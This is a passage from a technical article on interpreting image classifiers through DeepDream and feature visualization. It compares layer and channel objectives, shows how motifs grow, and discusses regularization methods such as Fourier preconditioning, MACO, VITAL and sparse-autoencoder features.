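Without those further terms, the first step goes in the same direction as DeepDream's, because the frozen weights and the current activations are still equal. After that the methods diverge. In the two-feature model the weights stay at 3 and 1, so each step adds 0.3 to A and 0.4 to B. B catches up after 20 steps, when both stand at 9, and never gets more than a third ahead of A. A caricature in this sense keeps the proportions of the original far better than a dream does, which makes it the more natural choice for finding out what a layer detects in a particular photograph.

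Mahendran and Vedaldi made caricatures of a photograph of a red fox using the VGG-M network. The first block of layers mainly saturated the colours. The second convolutional layer brought out long lines, the fourth brought out round shapes, and the fifth brought out the fox's head. The fully connected layers at the end of the network produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background where the photograph had none. A motif can evidently appear in new places even when the weights are frozen, probably because a unit in a fully connected layer draws on the whole image, so a second head anywhere in the picture can raise its activation further.

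### Where real networks depart from the model

The two-feature model assumes that $J$ never changes. In a real network it depends on the image, because every ReLU acts as a switch. In the notation of Roth and colleagues, adapted to a layer whose own output has passed through a ReLU, the Jacobian is

$$J(x) = \Phi^{L}_x W^{L} \cdots \Phi^{2}_x W^{2}\,\Phi^{1}_x W^{1}$$

where each $W$ holds the weights of one layer and each $\Phi_x$ is a mask of ones and zeros, with a one for every unit whose input is positive for the image $x$. As long as a step switches no unit on or off, the network responds to it exactly linearly, and the multiplication rule from the start of this section is exact rather than approximate. But a dream that paints an eye into a cloud must switch many units along the way. The gains change each time. A half-formed bird may activate lower-layer detectors of feathers and beaks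 through which the bird detector gets its input, and its gain may then rise as the bird takes shape. The model's steady factor of 1.4 has no equivalent in a real dream.

An inactive unit passes back no gradient, so nothing directly pushes the image towards its pattern. Taken strictly, this would mean a dream could never contain a feature the photograph did not already activate.

A single step of gradient ascent amplifies only what the network already detects, but over many steps it can also activate features that were silent at the start, because features overlap. Suppose the model has a third feature, C, with a gain of 2 and an input of −0.5, and that half of any change along A's pattern also counts as a change along C's. The first step moves the image by 0.3 units along A's pattern and raises C's input by 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3, to −0.2. The second step moves it by 0.33 units and raises C's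 input to 0.13. C is now on, and from here it grows by its own gain as well.

Overlap can also weaken a feature. In the model, A keeps growing even though B grows faster, because the two patterns use different pixels. But a dog's face and a patch of bark on the same part of the canvas compete for the same pixels, and strengthening the face can lower the bark detector's activation until it switches off. Features that fit together have an advantage. McCaig and colleagues noticed that motifs in their dreams tended to join up, for example into a field of petals or plates of similar size that neither overlapped nor interrupted one another. They attribute this to the objective, since a layer's total activation is higher when neighbouring features cooperate. In general, the pattern that grows fastest belongs to a group of features that reinforce one another, and may not match the preferred pattern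 of any one of them.

Finally, normalizing the steps rules out exponential growth. If the average change in the two-feature model is held at 0.25 units, its size in the first step, B overtakes A at step 7 instead of step 5. After 20 steps, the activations of A and B are 6.2 and 14.7 instead of 20 and 837, close to the values the original model reaches after eight steps. Normalization divides the whole gradient by one number, which does not change its direction, so the image mostly changes in the same way but more slowly. Clipping the colours to the displayable range slows it further.

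Octaves make it harder to divide the process into early and late steps, because each new octave restores fine detail from the photograph. That detail can give some features a new initial advantage after earlier amplification has already shaped the larger forms.

### Where motifs begin and how far they spread

Apart from the effects of the switches, a channel's gain should be roughly similar across the image because its filter is the same everywhere, so differences within a channel come mainly from the photograph. Suppose that feature B, with its factor of 1.4, has an activation of 1 where a knot in the bark looks a little like an eye, 0.1 where there is almost no resemblance, and 0.01 at a third position. These positions reach an activation of 3 after 4, 11 and 17 steps respectively. A resemblance ten times fainter delays the motif by only about seven steps, so resemblances far too faint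 for a person to notice can still become visible motifs if the run is long enough.

The published pictures fit this account, such as the towers on horizons and birds among leaves in the Google post. McCaig and colleagues, who ran DeepDream without a guide on layers from low to high, report that features grew from regions that already contained them rather than appearing at random. A layer that responds strongly to circles and arcs produced them around a person's eye socket. After many iterations, however, every region moved towards some feature that strongly activates the layer, which they describe as "essentially making something out of nothing".

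*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019), an essay on what such networks suggest about human art, gives an example of each stage. In one dream, meatballs became dogs' heads through changes so slight that, from a distance, the altered photograph looked much like the original. When DeepDream ran for longer on an image, the changes became much less subtle. Evans compares the subtler result to a caricature, in which a little visual information is enough to evoke a particular person. In the two-feature model, a feature with a high gain needs only a small change in the pixels to become strongly active, which may be one reason such slight changes are enough.

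These observations describe pictures selected by the people who made them. None of these writers tracked activations from step to step or measured the gains of the features that came to dominate. The place where a motif begins is also weak evidence about the effect of squaring. A plain sum of activations after a ReLU would also give inactive positions no gradient of their own, so motifs would still begin where the photograph already activates the detector. The later takeover by a few patterns is better evidence for compound growth, although a plain sum would also favour features with high gains, only more slowly.

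McCaig and colleagues caution that a dream does not show every shape and texture a layer can encode. It tends to show a "layer bias", their term for a strongly active state that gradient ascent tends to reach. After 20 steps of the two-feature model, a viewer would see almost nothing but B, although A is still active and was three times as strong as B in the photograph. A motif that fills a long dream is therefore evidence that the layer responds strongly to that pattern, but a missing motif is hardly evidence that the layer has no detector for it.

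## What a whole-layer dream shows that a single channel does not

A dream made from a photograph looks very different from a visualization of one channel, and it is tempting to credit the whole difference to DeepDream's layer objective. But the usual examples differ in two respects. A dream starts from a photograph and maximizes a whole layer, whereas a single-channel visualization normally starts from noise and maximizes one channel. Either start image works with either objective, which makes four combinations:

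| | Start from noise | Start from a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize one channel | A pattern that strongly excites the channel | How this photograph could change to excite the channel more |
| Maximize a whole layer | Patterns for which the layer has high gains | Patterns the layer already detects in this photograph, and later those with high gains |

Comparing two images isolates the effect of a single choice only if they share a row or a column. The most familiar comparison, between a crowded dream and a neat tile of one channel's pattern, changes both choices at once.

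### Neuron, channel and layer objectives

*Feature Visualization* lists the objectives in array notation, where $n$ is the layer, $x$ and $y$ give the position, $z$ is the channel, and a colon means "every value of this index". The guide leaves the sums implicit. They are easier to compare when written out, with $a_{p,c}$ for the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$:

| Objective | Array notation | Written out | Gradient that enters at the layer |
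|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer$_n$[x, y, z] | $a_{p,c}$ | 1 at one position of one channel, 0 elsewhere |
| Channel | layer$_n$[:, :, z] | $\sum_p a_{p,c}$ | 1 at every position of one channel, 0 elsewhere |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layer$_n$[:, :, :]² | $\sum_{p,c} a_{p,c}^2$ | the activations themselves, up to a factor of 2 |

The last column explains much of how the pictures look. The channel objective gives every position the same weight, so it favors the same pattern across the whole image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent from a random start on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another. Many channels in the middle layers of MobileNet, the smallest network, filled the picture with honeycombs, grids and spirals.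 Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that such tiling may help the network recognize objects in different poses and sizes. But the objective alone could produce most of the tiling, because each additional copy of the pattern raises the sum.

If a bird detector responds only to one cloud, its contribution to the layer objective makes just that cloud more bird-like. The channel objective for the same detector, with the activation measured before the ReLU, would make the grass more bird-like too.

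### Why a layer dream contains more kinds of pattern

For a 224 by 224 pixel input, the layer objective at GoogLeNet's module 4c includes all 100,352 activations (512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid). The channel objective includes 196 of them, and the neuron objective includes one.

Suppose a photograph has a sky and a hedge, and a layer has two channels of equal gain, one for birds and one for leaves. In the sky, the bird channel's activation is 4 and the leaf channel's is 1. In the hedge, these values are reversed. The layer objective therefore pushes four times as hard for birds as for leaves in the sky, and four times as hard for leaves as for birds in the hedge, so birds grow in the sky and leaves grow in the hedge. Maximizing the bird channel alone gives birds in both places and no leaves. If the starting image were noise, the two regions would be about equally bird-like and leaf-like,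 and only small random differences would favour one pattern over the other. The variety in a dream therefore comes from both the photograph and the objective.

A picture has room for fewer separate motifs than there are positions in the grid, because the filters below 4c overlap so much that a single activation can in principle depend on an entire 224-pixel image. A larger photograph has room for more motifs. At 1024 by 576 pixels, the grid grows to 64 by 36, or 2,304 positions.

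The positions also start out with unequal activations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, notes that most positions in an image, such as those on backgrounds, produce only small activations in this network (InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet). Because the layer objective sums the squares of the activations, a few strongly active regions supply most of its value at the start, and a short dream will mainly change those regions.

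The layer objective also brings out patterns that belong to no single channel. The module might detect fur, for example, through two channels that respond together in a ratio of 3 to 4. When their activations are 3 and 4, DeepDream passes back (3, 4), which strengthens the combination as a whole. A single-channel visualization passes back (1, 0) or (0, 1), and may show something else that the chosen channel also responds to. In mathematical terms, a sum of squares stays the same when one rotates the axes along which one measures the activations, so the layer objective doesn't assume that channels are the right units for describing what the layer detects. (The unsquared average in TensorFlow's tutorial lacks this property.)

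One can also optimize a chosen combination of channels. *Feature Visualization* adds a channel for black-and-white images to a channel for mosaics, which produces a black-and-white mosaic. But 512 channels form 130,816 pairs and far more groups of three or more. A dream automatically optimizes the combination that the photograph activates.

The claim that a layer dream shows more concepts than a single-channel visualization is based on how the objectives are built, not on a count of the concepts in finished pictures. It also compares only one dream with one single-channel picture. A complete set of single-channel visualizations covers more of a layer than any one dream could, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* has such a set for GoogLeNet. That set is better for an inventory of the channels. A dream is more useful for finding out which of the layer's patterns a particular photograph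 activates, or what several channels produce together.

### One channel, several facets

Even a complete set of single-channel pictures can mislead, because a channel often responds to more than one kind of image, while optimization generally produces one extreme example. When optimization starts from noise, the first steps favour whichever pattern raises the activation fastest. Later steps extend that pattern, and other patterns that activate the channel may never appear.

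*Feature Visualization* gives a simple case from module 4a, which the guide calls mixed4a. Ordinary optimization of channel 143 produces eyes and downward curves, and a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. To check, the guide optimizes several images at once and adds a "diversity term" that rewards differences between them. For each image $m$, it computes a table of dot products between channels,

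$$G^{(m)}_{ij} = \sum_p a_{p,i}\,a_{p,j}$$

which records which channels are active together, but not where. The diversity term is minus the total similarity between these tables over all pairs of images:

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{m' \neq m} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)}) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G^{(m')})}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)})\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m')})\|}$$

where vec writes a table out as one long list. With this term added, some images of channel 143 had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The channel appears to detect mostly the texture of fur, and the photographs that activate it support this. They include a spoon with a colour and texture close to a dog's coat.

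Fur with and without eyes is still one idea with several facets, but the diverse images for channel 55 of module 4e show cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe this channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such a unit polysemantic. They argue that it doesn't detect a subtle quality shared by cats and cars, because the optimized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork separately. They explain this by "superposition", in which the network spreads each feature over many channels, presumably to fit in more features than it has channels.

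A layer dream also can't reveal that channel 55 responds to both cats and cars. The channel helps strengthen whichever of the two is in the photograph, so each dream would look like the work of a detector for only one kind of object.

The diversity term can make the images differ in unnatural ways, and *Feature Visualization* warns that it can also introduce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes. An eye in an optimized image may therefore reflect the method more than the channel. However, a single picture represents some channels fairly well. Optimizing GoogLeNet's curve detectors with a diversity term still produced only curves, according to *Curve detectors*, an article on this family of units.

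### Changing only the start image

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* takes another approach, which also separates the effect of the start image from that of the objective. It maximizes the same unit ten times from ten different start images. The network is a variant of AlexNet, an older and shallower design than GoogLeNet, and the start images come from the training set:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and record the network's 4,096 activations in a late layer for each.
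2. Reduce these lists of numbers to points on a two-dimensional map on which similar images lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, which gives ten blurred pictures.
5. Run activation maximization from each of them.

For the class "bell pepper", one result showed a single red pepper on a white background, another showed several red peppers, and others showed yellow peppers or green ones still on the plant. Results for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Results for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and a façade at night.

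The objective was the same each time, so the differences between the ten pictures came from the starting photographs. This suggests that much of the variety in dreams comes from differences among the photographs people use, and that visualizing one channel from several photographs will produce some of that variety without a layer objective.

The start image can also contribute things that don't come from the objective. The network's top labels for two of the "grocery store" pictures were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* takes this as a sign that the method reveals real facets, since many training photographs labelled "grocery store" show rows of fruit. That is plausible, but a blurred average of fifteen photographs of fruit looks like fruit before any optimization. The number of facets isn't a finding either, because the user chooses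 it. Ten clusters give ten pictures whether or not the class has ten distinct kinds of image.

The same method works on hidden units when it starts from the 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images that activate a unit most. In the first two layers, a unit's facets hardly differed. From the third layer on, they differed in rotation, pose and colour, and then in the number of objects. In the highest layers they differed in subject, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance. A single picture per channel therefore leaves out the most in the upper layers, which produce DeepDream's recognizable animals.

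### The costs of maximizing everything at once

A whole-layer dream shows more patterns per picture than a single-channel image, but some of them suppress others. High-gain features grow fastest, and features that need the same pixels compete. The program also divides each step by the gradient's mean magnitude, so a strong gradient in one part of a photograph reduces the change elsewhere. If the gradient is 10 in one half and 1 in the other, the mean is 5.5, and with the notebook's step size of 1.5 the strong half changes by about 2.7 levels per step and the weak half by 0.27. Run on the weak half alone, the program would change it by 1.5 levels per step, more than five times as much. A motif can therefore be missing from part of a dream because something elsewhere in the photograph excites the layer more. Running the program on separate crops is an easy way to check for this.

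A viewer also can't tell which channels produced a motif, because the gradient adds up the contributions of all 512 and the picture doesn't show them separately. Olah and colleagues describe how GoogLeNet builds its dog-head detectors from detectors of eyes, snouts, fur and tongues in earlier layers. A dream from a layer with only those part detectors could still show a convincing dog's head if the photograph and the fit between the parts happened to bring them together.

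*Deepdream prototypes* (2015), an artist's gallery of images and animations, illustrates the problem. *Inceptionism*'s code led to animals such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". The artist reports that enhancing other layers, such as `inception_3a/relu_5x5_reduce`, uncovered less common classes, including bowls like chalices. That layer has 16 channels, each of which draws on a region only 27 pixels wide. If that layer alone produced the bowls, they came from curves and edges that lined up over many rounds of zooming, not from a bowl detector. The animations switched between layers, so another layer may have contributed.

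One could find candidates for the source of a motif by feeding the finished dream back into the network and listing the channels that are most active where the motif appears. Repeating the dream with those channels left out of the objective would then show whether the motif still forms. This test would only identify channels that matter to the motif. If a channel has several meanings, as channel 55 of module 4e does, the test would not show which of them produced the motif.

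Finally, the patterns that appear depend on the photographs. A photograph of clouds is unlikely to produce keyboards, even if the layer detects keyboards well. Surveying a layer with dreams therefore takes many unrelated photographs, and the survey can still miss any feature that none of them activates. Single-channel visualization from noise avoids this problem because the user can choose a channel that none of the available photographs activates.

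### Amplifying one feature in a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* combines the channel objective with a photograph as the start image, and so names the feature in advance while keeping the context in which it occurs. Without any restraint, such optimization tends to alter the entire image in the manner of DeepDream. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a penalty. In simplified notation, it looks for

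$$\max_x\; f_v(\tau(x)) \;-\; \lambda\,\bigl\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\bigr\|$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $f_v$ the activation of the chosen feature, $f_\ell$ the activations of a comparison layer, and $\tau$ a random crop with some added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops, and applies the same crop to the photograph and to the altered image before comparing them. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too low, new patterns spread everywhere, and if it is too high, the picture barely changes.

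The result also depends on which layer is used to compare the images. Comparing them pixel by pixel leads to faint patterns all over the picture, because many tiny changes add little to the measured difference. Comparing them in a late layer allows distortions that do not affect that layer's activations. An early layer works best, and the changes then fall mostly on details of the photograph that already activate the feature.

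Amplifying a class score can explain particular mistakes. The network classified a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and amplifying the "truck" score turned the folds of a curtain into a truck's side. It classified an archery scene as a chainsaw, and amplifying that score turned the arrows' orange tips into the saw's handle and their grey shafts into its blade. A layer dream of either photograph might have strengthened the same details, but along with many others and without linking them to the error.

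The method can still insert something that the photograph doesn't contain, as with the iguana and the school bus. *Feature Accentuation* proposes showing a change only where a separate calculation, called attribution, indicates that the original pixels contributed to the feature. Software usually scales each attribution map to its own largest value, which would make even a trace of "bus" in the iguana look important. The paper instead uses one scale for a large set of photographs, so an image with no sign of the feature can remain unchanged.

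As a check, *Feature Accentuation* compares the activations that different images produce in every layer. In most layers, ordinary visualizations of a class correlate only weakly with photographs of that class. Accentuated photographs correlate more strongly with those photographs than the photographs do with one another. The first result is a serious problem for visualizations from noise, which apparently activate the right output through unusual activity in earlier layers. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good caricature would probably pass the same test. An accentuated image begins as a photograph, the penalty keeps it close to one, and the optimization removes some of what makes that photograph untypical of its class.

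Accentuation also requires the user to choose the feature, so it can't replace a dream for discovering features. A user could first run a dream to suggest what a layer detects in a photograph, then accentuate the layer's most active channels one by one to trace each pattern to its source.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

If channel 55 stands for cats, foxes and cars, then choosing a channel is itself a mistake, however good the picture. *Feature Visualization* observes that random combinations of channels often look meaningful too, though less often than single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a way to find better combinations. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

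$$a \;\approx\; b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

Here $a$ is the list of channel activations at one position, $b$ a constant, $d_i$ the combination of channels that represents feature $i$, and $f_i(a)$ how active that feature is. Since $f_i$ depends on the pixels through $a$, gradient ascent can maximize it the same way it maximizes a channel.

Gorton trained such autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet. One channel in module 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two that each detected one orientation and a third that still detected both. When Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was a flaw of the autoencoder rather than something the network uses. She also found detectors for curve orientations that no single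 channel covers, so visualizing every channel of the layer would not have revealed them. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this to modules 4a to 4e, which include the default layer for dreams. His autoencoders have 16 features for every channel, or 8,192 for module 4c, and at most 32 are active at any position. In the channels from the 5×5 filters of 4b and 4c, he found features for animals that face left or right or stand on one side of the picture. In module 4d he found features for fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. This is direct evidence that the middle of GoogLeNet contains detectors specific to dogs, though his examples do not establish what share of the features are for dogs. He trained on the ten positions in each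 image with the largest total activation. These positions also count most in the layer objective, so his features may overrepresent the same foreground objects that dreams do.

Cleaner features have not always produced clearer pictures. Bozoukov describes visualizations from these modules as often very abstract, and relied on photographs that activate a feature to make sense of them. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) identifies the features of a vision model by such photographs alone. One of its features responds mainly to gulls and similar birds, another to heads and throats across many classes. It notes that vision has no equivalent of the automatic labels that language models can write for features of text. (For language models, *ADAPT* (2026) carries the optimization itself over, searching for prompts that activate a chosen feature.)

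Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, had more success with pictures, on an easier problem. He trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on a small set of easily distinguished classes. Optimizing an image from noise for one feature produced first circles and then the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Flovik also edited the network's weights to test what features do, which a picture can't show. Weakening the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and changed little else.

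*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between channels and autoencoder features, optimizing images for both in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the images that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. One autoencoder feature gave human figures. Another gave strokes running from top left to bottom right. The images that activated this feature had such different subjects that the common diagonal was hard to see without the optimized picture.

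The optimization found images that strongly excited the raw channel but conveyed no single idea. The channel's activation reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. Every test that started from random noise ended in fine-grained noise, for both raw channels and autoencoder features. To get readable results, Szokalski and Modrzejewski had to start from an image that the generator had made with the chosen feature turned up, which they compare to DeepDream's use of a photograph.

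They attribute any difference between the two kinds of picture to the autoencoder. Some of it could also come from tuning, because they tuned the two versions separately and ended up with different smoothing, different penalties, and a tenfold difference in how strongly they turned up the feature in the start image. They also judged the pictures by eye, in one layer of one model. The result fits what Gorton found in GoogLeNet, but doesn't measure how much clearer autoencoder features are.

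A more basic drawback of autoencoders, for someone who wants to learn about a network's training data, is that they require many photographs as well as the network's weights. Gorton and Bozoukov trained their autoencoders on activations from ImageNet itself, and Bozoukov used about a billion activation vectors per layer. An outsider without the training set would have to substitute other photographs, and the autoencoder would learn only the features that those photographs activate.

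## Keeping the image readable and what the constraints add

Most of the single-channel pictures described so far came from programs that do more than follow the gradient. *Feature Visualization* also shows that following the gradient alone produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns, to which the network responds strongly. Tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. After a long run, some of what the channel detects in real photographs also appears, but the fine patterns still dominate.

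Every constraint used to keep the image readable adds an assumption about what images look like. Someone who wants to learn about a network's training data therefore has to know which parts of the image come from that assumption.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Long waves (low frequencies) make up broad shapes and gradual shading, while waves only two or three pixels long (high frequencies) make up fine grain and sharp edges. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but the gradient often has large high-frequency components. Zhu and Cangelosi link this to networks' sensitivity to small, fine-grained changes.

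A simple calculation shows why fine patterns are so effective. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 in no order a person could see. Raising each value that has a positive weight by one level out of 255, and lowering each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, increases the sum by about 1,505 without noticeably changing any single pixel.

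Adversarial examples rely on the same effect. An attacker keeps the change small and aims for a wrong label, whereas activation maximization lets the changes accumulate. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until its activations in the last layer before the class scores nearly matched those of an entirely different photograph. The altered photograph still looked like the original to a person. A large rise in activation therefore doesn't guarantee that anything recognizable will appear.

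The network's architecture adds further fine patterns. Some convolutions have a stride of 2, so the filter moves two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. If all weights and incoming gradients equal 1, the backward pass gives a row of pixels the gradients 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, whatever the photograph shows. Max-pooling is even more uneven because it passes the gradient to only one position in each neighbourhood. *Feature Visualization* regards these operations as an important cause of the patterns, but not a full explanation.

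Some of the noise may contain features the network uses. Zhu and Cangelosi point to evidence that networks classify ordinary photographs partly by high-frequency features that people can't recognize. If so, removing the fine patterns makes an image easier to read but also makes it a less complete picture of what activates the unit.

### Shifts, penalties and blurring

The weakest remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that work in several positions keep growing. A row of alternating bright and dark pixels becomes its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps, while a shape 40 pixels wide hardly changes. *Feature Visualization* made its own pictures using random shifts, rotations of up to five degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. DeepDream has only random shifts and octaves. The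 octaves establish broad shapes on a small copy of the image before there is room for fine detail.

These transformations use no outside images, and they hide little except features that depend on an exact position, angle or size. But *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they fail on modern architectures, however many of them one applies.

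A stronger remedy penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi used such a penalty, called total variation, for their reconstructions. In a common form it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2$$

Penalising squared differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise, but it also suppresses edges. A jump of 10 levels between two neighbouring pixels adds 100 to the penalty, while an even rise of 10 levels over ten pixel steps adds only 10. Blurring the image after every update has a similar effect because it weakens high frequencies most. A bilateral filter reduces the loss of detail by smoothing flat areas while preserving strong edges. Even so, fine features that the network relies on, such as whiskers or the small letters of a watermark, may not be visible in the resulting image.

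### Optimization in Fourier space

A program can smooth the gradient before adding it to the picture, instead of smoothing the picture itself. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, for example, has a mode that splits the gradient into coarser and finer detail and scales them to similar strength. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently reinforces it.

*Feature Visualization* explains such methods as a change of coordinates, which specialists in optimization call preconditioning. The program describes the image by the strengths of its waves (its Fourier coefficients) instead of its pixel values, and scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical photographs. If $u$ stands for the new coordinates, $S$ for the conversion back to pixels, and $g$ for the gradient with respect to the pixels, then

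$$x = Su, \qquad u \leftarrow u + \varepsilon S^{\top}g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon SS^{\top}g$$

Suppose the gradient is 1 for a long wave and 3 for a short one. In pixel coordinates, the short wave grows three times as fast. If $S$ multiplies the long wave by 10 and the short one by 1, the changes become proportional to 100 and 3, because $S$ is applied twice.

The new coordinates can still describe every image, so the images with the highest activation are the same as before. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the optimization or also alters its result. Its images were still improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the optimization had not finished. But with all other constraints switched off, the change of coordinates also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, perhaps by leading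 to a different local peak.

The distinction matters less for a dream because it stops long before it reaches any peak. In the linear model of the feedback loop, the matrix that drives growth changes from $JJ^{\top}$ to $JSS^{\top}J^{\top}$, which favors features with broad patterns over those with fine ones. If the new scaling doubled the gain of the bark detector in the two-feature model and halved that of the dog-face detector, a long dream would fill with bark, even with the same network and photograph.

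### Fixing the strength of each frequency

Fel and colleagues traced the failure on recent networks to high frequencies. They averaged the spectra of Fourier-based visualizations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and found much more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. They did not observe this in older networks such as VGG.

Their method, MACO, stops the optimization from changing the strengths at all. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

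$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(\text{photograph})|$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $r$ the magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this division because people recognize objects mainly from phase. It halves the number of values to optimize, and besides the constraint the method needs only random crops and added noise.

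Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 48% to 84% of pictures made from a vision transformer with MACO, compared with 25% to 62% for the earlier Fourier method. In a separate test, 174 people chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. People who had first seen MACO visualizations of the unit chose correctly more often than people who had seen Fourier visualizations. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualizations.

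The images that activate a unit most strongly are apparently not the ones people can read. On one transformer, MACO's images raised the class score to 5.1. Without the random crops and noise, and without the mask that hides unimportant areas, the score reached 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs.

MACO's fixed magnitudes can't add a dog's face to an image, because an average spectrum contains no shapes, but they can hide a feature. Every image must have the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, so if a unit responds to a dense, fine texture, that texture can't fill the image. Fel and colleagues concede that showing spurious features may require images with an unnatural spectrum.

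### Matching reference photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image's activations to those of reference photographs instead of maximizing them. The method takes photographs, usually 50 from a class, and records the distribution of each channel's activations across positions. It then optimizes an image from noise until its channels have similar distributions. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 1, 9 and 4, and the reference values, sorted and averaged, are 0, 2 and 5. The method pairs the values by rank, so the targets are 0, 5 and 2. The largest activation has to fall from 9 to 5, whereas DeepDream would have raised it further. This discourages the repetition of one motif across the image.

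For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most, and the method weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. The weighting is meant to exclude things that only appear alongside the feature, such as grass behind an animal's ear.

Görgün and colleagues then had CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, name the class in each picture. The table gives the percentage it named correctly:

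| Network | Real photographs | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

Görgün and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, 58 participants scored pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched a class name or a set of reference images, and VITAL received roughly ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) as competing methods. The methods were much closer in the second study, which followed the task with partly covered photographs. For units inside the network, its 42 participants answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The results for MACO also differ from those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers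 recognized 82% to 97% of the pictures they made from a ResNet. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO pictures made from itself. The two teams used different versions of the network and different image sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

VITAL's high scores are weaker evidence about the network than they seem, because the method builds its pictures to resemble photographs of the class. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references for ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. The references had changed what the pictures showed, and this could not be detected from ResNet50's classifications.

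The method also matches how strongly each channel responds but not where in the image it responds, which makes its pictures of complex scenes worse. People had trouble recognizing an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner, and a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure.

### Learned generators

The strongest constraint is a generator, a second network trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. Gradient ascent then changes $z$ instead of the pixels:

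$$\max_z\; f(G(z))$$

This is again a change of coordinates, but the generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to make. *Feature Visualization* describes the results as the most photorealistic, but warns that viewers may be unable to tell what came from the network and what from the generator. Fel and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because a generator would score well on realism regardless of what the network contributed.

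Gradient ascent through a generator also favours whatever the generator can easily produce. A feature's gain depends on both $J$ and the generator's Jacobian, $J_G$. A generator trained on many photographs of dogs may need only a small change in $z$ to add a dog, which gives dog-like features an advantage unrelated to the network under examination.

Recent methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao et al., 2026) first converts the starting photograph into CLIP features. A small autoencoder, trained with the target unit's responses, then shifts these features towards values associated with high activation. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the shifted features, without passing any gradient from the target to the pixels.

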